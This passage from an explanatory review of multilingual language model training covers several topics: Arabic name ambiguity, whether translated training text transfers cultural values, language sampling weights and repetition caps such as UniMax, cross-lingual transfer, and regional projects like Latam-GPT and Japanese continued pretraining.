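The model had trouble with Arab places and women's names in Arabic, but almost none in English. Models also adapted better to Arab contexts in English on all versions of the gap-filling test except those about food and drink. This suggests that too much Western content in the training text is not the only problem, since English text presumably contains at least as much of it and models should then do worse in English.

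Naous and Xu trace much of the difference to words with several meanings. The name of the dish makloube is also the Arabic word for "flipped", and many towns are named after ordinary words. Arabic has no capital letters to distinguish these names from the ordinary words. Western names, which Arabic writers spell out by sound, rarely have a second meaning. Among the most frequent Arab place names, models of about 70 billion parameters recognized roughly 70% of those with a second meaning and nearly 90% of the others. They also recognized nearly 90% of Western place names, so ambiguity could account for most of the gap for common place names.

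Other languages written in the Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane is also a Persian word for "weight", and models did worse on Arab names that occur often in Persian, Urdu and similar text. Tokenization also matters, because a town named after a very frequent word usually shares a single token with it. Models did worst on single-token names and better on names split into several tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more of these shared tokens, scored lowest.

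This evidence is correlational, and it concerns recognizing names more than preferring them. It also doesn't overturn the ranking of the six corpora. The tests of Wikipedia and local news used the same Arabic words, with the same double meanings, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain why Wikipedia scored higher. But a model's Western score in Arabic can't measure how much translated text it was trained on, because part of that score would remain even if Arabs had written all the text.

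### Emotion, values and moral norms

The advice about parents and Thanksgiving raises the question of whether a model that learns Hindi from translated American text also learns American ideas about feelings and duties. None of these tests measures this. To test it directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on native text and one on translated text, and compare their judgements about emotion or conduct with those of native speakers. No study appears to have isolated the effect of translation in this way.

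The closest comparison is on insults and hate speech. Velasco and Roque tuned all their Indonesian models on the same translated examples of toxic language, then tested them on native Indonesian text with three labels. The figures are balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 33%.

| Parameters | No pretraining | Translated text | Translated text, then 1 billion native tokens | Native text |
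|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.3% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| 355 million | 41.8% | 44.1% | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| 774 million | 41.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% | 54.7% |

In toxicity detection, pretraining on translated text gave between 11% and 31% of the benefit of pretraining on native text. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, however, models pretrained on translated text scored within two points of those pretrained on native text in Indonesian, and did better than them in Tamil. Velasco and Roque conclude that toxicity depends on cultural nuance, which is plausible because what counts as an insult varies between societies.

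The result shows that something important was missing from the translated text, but it could have been vocabulary rather than norms. This explanation is simpler and fits just as well. A model must know a word to recognize it as an insult. Half of the English source was educational web text, which contains little slang, and a translator may soften what there is. The native models were also trained on 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the translated ones.

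Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested a model's values directly. They further trained mT5, a multilingual model, on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia. Human translators had translated the same sentences into Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian. Before and after this training, the model filled the gap in 237 statements in 13 languages. The statements were based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. One statement is about whether it is important to do interesting work.

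After 2,000 sentences of new text, between 9% and 43% of the answers changed when the text was religious, and between 7% and 35% when it came from Wikipedia or news. For each test language, mostly the same answers changed whatever language the new text was in, and only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of those languages. This suggests that many of the answers were unstable to begin with. Models of three different sizes agreed on only about 80% of the questions, so a change in a fifth of the answers need not reflect the values in the text. The best sign in the study that content mattered is that the Bible and the Quran had different effects on answers to religious questions. But every sentence in the main experiment was either a translation or the source of a translation, and the study has no matching set of native text for comparison.

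Evidence from later training stages suggests a cultural effect but does not establish one. *CIDAR* (2024) found that an Arabic model tuned on translated English instructions gave the worst answers for both cultural relevance and grammar, behind versions tuned on instructions that people had adapted to Arab culture. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) found that small Hindi and Bengali models wrote worse stories when trained on translated stories than when trained on stories an AI had written in those languages, with overall scores of 6.4 against 8.2 in Hindi and 7.1 against 8.0 in Bengali. This comparison provides little evidence about values, because the ratings covered grammar, fluency, creativity and completeness, and neither set of training stories was native.

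Some studies examine translated text itself rather than its effect in training. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), readers rated English emails that a model had translated into Japanese. The average appropriateness rating was 5.52 when the model was simply asked to translate and 5.83 when it was told how to adapt the message to Japanese readers. The difference is small but statistically significant, and suggests that a plain translation keeps some of the English writer's manners. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) used a classifier to detect values such as tradition or security in political and news sentences. The classifier did no worse on machine translations (an F1 of 0.32) than on original English (0.25). The two groups contained different sentences, so this doesn't prove that translation preserves values, but the result would be hard to explain if translation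 removed them.

Both results make it more plausible that assumptions about conduct reach the training corpus. Whether a model then adopts them depends on the rest of its training data, and testing finished chatbots is a poor way to find out. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked three leading models for advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries and compared 840 answers with survey data. On average, the advice was more individualist than the local population, most of all in Nigeria. In Japan it was less individualist, apparently because the models followed a traditional stereotype of the country. A simple transfer of American assumptions should have produced the same lean everywhere. English pretraining text, translated pages, tuning examples and the company's rules could all contribute, and an outsider can't separate their effects.

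*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) presents moral questions in six languages. A control uses scenarios and judgements from native speakers, which removes the effect of translating the questions. The training text stays the same throughout, so the study can't show where differences in the answers between languages come from.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) translated a test of social stereotypes into seven languages. In English, all three models strongly preferred the sentence in which an elderly woman needs help with a smartphone. After translation, the preference survived in some languages and reversed in others, and the models' preferences diverged. A lower score in Hindi may therefore mean that the translated item no longer works as intended. Translated items also leave out stereotypes that exist only locally. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) criticizes datasets that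 use machine translation to transfer emotion labels from one language to another. This assumes that people everywhere feel the same about the same sentence, which a cultural test should measure.

An experiment that isolates the effect of translation would need at least three sets of text on the same subjects and of the same length. For Hindi, the first could be advice columns by Hindi-speaking writers, the second American columns translated into Hindi, and the third the original Hindi columns machine-translated into English and back. The third set would have the style of a translation but the ideas of the Hindi-speaking writers. If models trained on the first and third sets gave different advice, the cause would be translation itself, while a difference between models trained on the second and third would come from the source culture. The questions would have to come from Hindi speakers,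 and each model would need several training runs, because the experiments with mT5 show how easily answers about values change for no cultural reason.

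## Changing the language mix of a corpus

A developer who wants a model to learn more Swahili has four options. The cheapest is to sample the Swahili text already in the corpus more often during training. The developer can also collect more text by Swahili speakers, translate text from other languages, or take a finished model and continue its pretraining on Swahili. Many projects combine several of these. Sampling the same text more often adds no new text, and translation adds text but little local knowledge, as the Norwegian and Indonesian tests suggest.

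### Sampling weights

The standard way to reweight a corpus uses a single formula. If *n* is the amount of text in a language and *a* is a power between 0 and 1, then

share of training = *n*^*a* / (the sum of *n*^*a* over all languages)

A power of 1 keeps the natural shares, and a power of 0 gives every language the same share. Suppose a corpus has 90 billion tokens in one language, 9 billion in another and 1 billion in a third. Raising 90, 9 and 1 to the power of 0.3 gives 3.86, 1.93 and 1, which add up to 6.79. The new shares are therefore about 57%, 28% and 15%.

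If training uses 100 billion tokens, the size of the whole corpus, about 15 billion of them must come from the smallest language. That language has only 1 billion, so the model trains on each of its documents about 15 times. More than a third of the text in the largest language goes unused.

| Power | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Passes through the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
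| 0.7 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 14.7 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33.3 |

Papers often give the "temperature", which is 1 divided by the power. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the temperatures of five multilingual models. Two of them, XLM-R and mT5, used 3.33, which corresponds to a power of 0.3.

Real corpora are far more uneven than the example. In mC4, the corpus used to train mT5, English had 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. A power of 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 31. English still dominates, but a training run of one trillion tokens repeats the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. A single power sets both the balance among the large languages and the repetition of the small ones, and there may be no value that suits both.

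Raising a language's weight also raises the weight of any text mislabelled as that language. According to Chung and colleagues, only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. They therefore kept only documents whose label had a confidence of at least 0.95, which removed 6% of all documents, but 86% of the Welsh ones and 85% of the Sindhi ones.

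### How often text can be repeated

A model trained too often on the same pages begins to memorize them, and its predictions for new text in that language get worse. It may also reproduce private details from those pages, and the repetition uses computing time that could have gone to new text. Larger models memorize more easily. When Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes with a power of 0.3, the largest, with 13 billion parameters, showed clear damage in Yoruba, while the smallest showed no obvious damage.

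Their remedy, UniMax, limits the number of passes through any language's text. The developer chooses a training budget and a cap, and the program goes through the languages from smallest to largest. At each language, it divides the remaining budget equally among those that have not yet received a share. If that share would exceed the cap, the language gets only the capped amount, and the rest stays in the budget for the others.

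In the example, with a budget of 100 billion tokens and a cap of four passes, an equal split would give each language about 33 billion tokens. The smallest language can supply only 4 billion, which leaves 96 billion for the other two. Half of that is 48 billion, but the middle language is capped at 36 billion, so the largest gets 60 billion. The shares are 60%, 36% and 4%. Compared with a power of 0.3, the middle language gains the most, and the smallest language's share is about a quarter as large.

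UniMax did slightly better than either natural shares or a power of 0.3 on TyDi QA, a reading test whose questions native speakers wrote in each language. In a longer run, the average scores were 83.1 for UniMax, 82.8 for a power of 0.3 and 81.2 for natural shares. English made up 47.7% of training for the largest model trained on natural shares and about 1% for the UniMax model, but their English scores differed by only about 1%.

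Developers still use the method. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes continued training with a cap of six passes over any language's data. The model was trained for one pass over the Swedish and Persian data, about 1.8 over the Finnish, 4.5 over the Estonian and six over the data for each of the other languages.

The right cap is less certain than it seemed in 2023. A common rule of thumb allows about four passes, but it comes from experiments in which the whole corpus was repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the case that matters here, a scarce language mixed with plentiful English. In more than 2,000 training runs, they limited the supply of German, French, Swahili or specialized text and varied its weight. The number of passes is

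passes = weight × total training tokens / available tokens in the language

Whether a model began to overfit depended on the number of passes over the same data, regardless of the combination of weight and supply behind it. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model was trained on more than five times as many tokens, so both weights come to about 20 passes.

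By this standard, the 15 passes in the worked example are acceptable. But the models in the study had at most 805 million parameters, and larger ones overfit sooner. The study also used ordinary German text, limiting the amount for the experiment. A language with only 50 million tokens on the web may have little besides scripture and mislabelled pages, so 15 passes over its text may not be acceptable.

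Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with adding lower-quality text. After 30 billion tokens of training on English, a model trained on the top 10% of documents had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for one trained on the top 1%. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For a small language, a looser quality filter may therefore help more than a higher sampling weight, provided the added pages are really in that language.

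### How languages help or crowd out one another

Giving one language a larger share of a fixed training budget leaves less for the others. Whether the model gets worse at those languages depends on how much training in one language improves its performance in another.

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, found that adding English can help considerably when a language has little training text. They limited Arabic to 200 million tokens and trained about 1,000 models, some on Arabic alone and some on Arabic and English. At 1.43 billion parameters, adding English lowered the loss on new Arabic text by 12.9%, while adjusting the training settings of the Arabic-only model lowered it by only 3.1%. Adding English helped as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text. The best share of Arabic in the mix fell as the models grew, from 33% at 380 million parameters to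 10% at 1.43 billion.

On a test of school science, the benefit was equivalent to having 2 to 13 times as much Arabic text. The higher figure warrants caution because the test was machine-translated from English, and the gain might be much smaller on questions about Arab history or cooking. The mixed models also had more training overall. At the largest size, they processed up to 97 billion tokens, while the Arabic-only models stopped at 20 billion. Jeha and colleagues accept this because they treat text, not computing time, as the scarce resource.

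Raising the share of English does not always harm a model's performance in other languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 30 languages and varied the share of English from 0 to 100%. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English passed roughly 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English, that loss stayed about the same even at 60% English. The amount of text in a language apparently matters more than its share of the corpus.

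Foroutan and colleagues then increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, with English fixed at 40%. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When those proportions were raised to the power 0.3, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute the increases to noisy text in the smallest languages, which the lower power upweights. However, natural proportions give those languages almost no training, so the result shows how much upweighting them harms performance in the larger languages but provides little evidence of how much it helps the small ones.

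The broadest evidence on pairs of languages comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 774 experiments. The researchers trained models half on one language and half on another, and counted how many tokens each needed to match a model trained on one language alone. If a mixed model needs exactly twice as many tokens, the second language has neither helped nor hindered. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training data.

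English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Pairs that shared a script interfered with each other less (average score −0.23) than pairs that didn't (−0.39). Help was often one-sided. Except among close relatives such as French and Spanish, a language that benefits from another may not help it in return.

Longpre and colleagues estimate that quadrupling the number of languages without losing quality in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text. Each language needs about a third less text than before because what the model learns from one language partly carries over to others. Total computation rises 3.8-fold, slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

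These findings conflict less than they seem to. Training on one language worsens a model's performance in others when the model is small or the total budget is fixed, and improves it most when one of the languages has little text. But nearly all the evidence comes from loss or general tests, which may not reflect a model's knowledge of the places where a language is spoken.

### What more Japanese training improves

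Takase and Honda compared models' general skill and local knowledge separately. Some of the models were trained on a large amount of Japanese from the start, while others were versions of Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 that Japanese groups had trained further. Three tests covered Japanese culture, and two others, on school mathematics and general knowledge, were translated from English. They measured training compute as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

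The table gives average scores calculated from their results. The figure for Japanese training counts only training on Japanese text, including the training the original model had already received.

| Model (parameters) | Japanese tokens | Japanese cost (Llama 3.1 = 1) | Culture | Translated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 274 billion | 1.0 | 43 | 41 |
| Swallow, from Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 484 billion | 1.8 | 70 | 48 |
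| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 144 billion | 2.1 | 54 | 69 |
| ELYZA, from Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 164 billion | 2.4 | 62 | 66 |
| ABEJA, from Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 214 billion | 3.1 | 68 | 45 |
| Sarashina 2.2 (3 billion) | 2,339 billion | 3.2 | 67 | 45 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 (13 billion) | 911 billion | 5.4 | 67 | 47 |

Scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used to train on Japanese text, so each doubling of that compute added about the same number of points. Scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total training compute, regardless of language. Sarashina, with 3 billion parameters, scored higher on culture than a Qwen 2.5 model more than ten times its size, but much lower on the translated tests.

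The pattern is plausible, but the fit is loose. R², the proportion of the variation in scores that the trend accounts for, was 0.57 for culture and 0.60 for the translated tests. Takase and Honda compared existing models from different developers, which also differ in the quality of their training text and in later tuning. Swallow has the highest culture score in the table, though its training used only about a third as much compute on Japanese text as LLM-jp's. The token counts for Llama and Qwen are estimates from sampled output. A controlled experiment would train one model design on different amounts of Japanese and hold everything else constant.

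Continued training can also make a model worse at some tasks. ABEJA scored 14 points higher on culture than the Qwen model it started from, but its score on Japanese school mathematics fell from 76.0 to 32.8.

Takase and Honda conclude that continued training has no cost advantage over starting from scratch, but they include the cost of training the original model on all its Japanese text. A developer who downloads Llama 3.1 doesn't pay for that training, so continued training still saves them money. Longpre and colleagues counted only the new training. With models of 2 billion parameters, continuing from a multilingual model gave the lower loss up to a budget of between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, starting from scratch was better, but few languages have that much text.

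### Collecting native text

If local knowledge depends on the amount of text in a language, improving it requires finding more text. Common Crawl's Web Languages Project collects web addresses from speakers. It has about 4,700 addresses, from 266 contributions by 67 people, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). In September 2025, the lists for 42 languages still needed checking by a native speaker.

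Seven of those 42 languages have no label of their own in CLD2. One is Mandarin, which CLD2 presumably counts as Chinese. For the other six, including Acehnese, Sardinian and Chokwe, the project could bring in pages without changing the published language table. When it launched the project, Common Crawl (2024) also announced a labelling campaign to eventually train a small classifier that would help the crawler choose pages in more languages.

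The effect of the contributed addresses is unclear. Basque, one of the 42, rose from 0.031% of pages in the September 2025 crawl to 0.049% in March 2026, while Japanese and Korean rose by only about a tenth. The new addresses may have contributed to the rise, but so may other changes in how the crawler chose its pages. Counting the pages it reached only through the contributed addresses would show how much they added.

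Regional projects also collect text that was never on the open web. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is a well-known recent example. AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) reports that partner organizations supplied private collections and that the team generated synthetic text for underrepresented subjects. The first version works in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and the team plans to add Indigenous languages later.

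The Latam-GPT team continued the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 297 billion tokens. In the model card on Hugging Face, the team lists 20 countries, from Mexico to Argentina, and more than 75 institutions, and promises a data catalogue, but does not give the amount of text from each country. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, which describes an earlier and smaller version of the corpus, says that Brazil and Mexico contributed most of the material. A large share is to be expected, since these two countries have about half of Latin America's population. It is still unclear whether the corpus has enough text from Honduras or Paraguay to make a difference.

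The project's supporters say Spanish and Portuguese make up about 4% and 2% of the data used to train large models, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Those numbers are close to the two languages' shares of Common Crawl, 4.7% and 2.1%. The share in a particular model can be far lower. For example, only 0.3% of Llama 3.1's sampled output was in Spanish.

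In *Latam GPT*, a presentation, Florez (2026), the head of the pretraining team, puts the cost of the continued training at about $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The saving is probably larger, since Llama 3.1 had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. However, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73% to 63% during the continued training. The team tried to limit such losses by mixing science and mathematics back into the training data.

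Some of the loss remained in the finished model. vgaraujov's blog post *Local Knowledge at a Price* compared it with Llama 3.1 on general tests in Spanish. The model scored lower on nearly all of them, for example 69.0 against 75.4 on a test of emotional understanding. Its gains were on CHOCLO, a set of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, geography, traditions and public figures. CENIA built both the model and CHOCLO. CENIA's manager, Rodrigo Durán, told the newspaper La Tercera that the model is weaker at complex reasoning but better on Latin America.

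A region with more text and money can pretrain a model from scratch, which lets the developers choose the whole language mix instead of adding to Meta's. Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card* describes a model pretrained on 9.37 trillion tokens of 35 European languages and computer code, over 30 times as many as in the Latam-GPT corpus.

### Which mix to aim for

A developer using any of these methods still has to choose the target mix. Common Crawl wants its archive to represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture" (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). That is a sensible aim for an archive, but a developer who copies the web's proportions also underrepresents people who cannot publish there. The main alternatives are to set each language's share by its number of speakers, to give every language an equal share, or to set shares by user demand.

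If the Japanese pattern holds elsewhere, a simple calculation connects the three. Suppose that the benefit of a model in each language rises with the logarithm of the text *x* in that language, and that each language has a weight *w* for how much its benefit counts. The total is

*w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + …

For a fixed amount of text, this total is largest when each language's share is proportional to its weight. If every person counts equally, each language's share is proportional to its number of speakers. If every language counts equally, the shares are equal, and if every customer counts equally, they are proportional to demand. The choice of mix therefore depends mostly on whose benefit should count. The calculation leaves out what a model learns about one language from text in another, and it assumes an unlimited supply of text.

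For languages with little text, the amount available limits their share of training whichever target is chosen. According to Chung and colleagues, mC4 had roughly 26 million tokens of Yoruba. If a trillion training tokens were divided equally among mC4's 107 languages, each would get 9.3 billion, which would require more than 350 passes over the Yoruba text. A share based on Yoruba's approximately 45 million speakers would still require about 150 passes. With a limit of 20 passes, Yoruba could make up at most about 0.05% of the training tokens under either target. The choice of target makes more difference for languages such as Hindi and Indonesian, which have many speakers and a fair amount of text.

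Setting each language's share of the text by its number of speakers treats people equally wherever they live. English would get about 13% and Hindi about 5%, which is about 25 times Hindi's share of the crawl. Icelandic would get about 0.003%, too little for a useful model unless the model learned much from related languages. Speaker numbers are also disputed, as with Swahili, and they don't show which language people want to read. An Indian engineer, for example, may want technical answers in English.

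Equal shares protect languages like Icelandic, and people who want to keep a language in use have a strong reason to prefer them. But they disadvantage speakers of large languages and give the noise in small collections more weight in training. The result also depends on where linguists draw the boundaries between languages. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian would get three shares if counted separately and one if counted as a single language, and Arabic could get one share or a dozen.

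A language mix that matches demand is the easiest for a company to defend, because it puts the training where people will use it. But people seldom use a model that works badly in their language, so measured demand partly reflects the existing mix, as well as income and internet access. TeleSemana cites Microsoft's estimate that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Weighting languages by those users would favour the ones that already have the most text. A survey of which language people would choose if the quality were equal would be a better guide than usage records.

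Chung and colleagues call for sampling methods that consider both languages and speakers. One possibility is to guarantee each language a minimum amount of text, as far as the limit on repetition allows, and divide the rest according to number of speakers or demand. Experiments by Foroutan and colleagues support setting that minimum in tokens, since models performed about as well in the other languages when the share of English grew, as long as the amount of text in those languages stayed the same.
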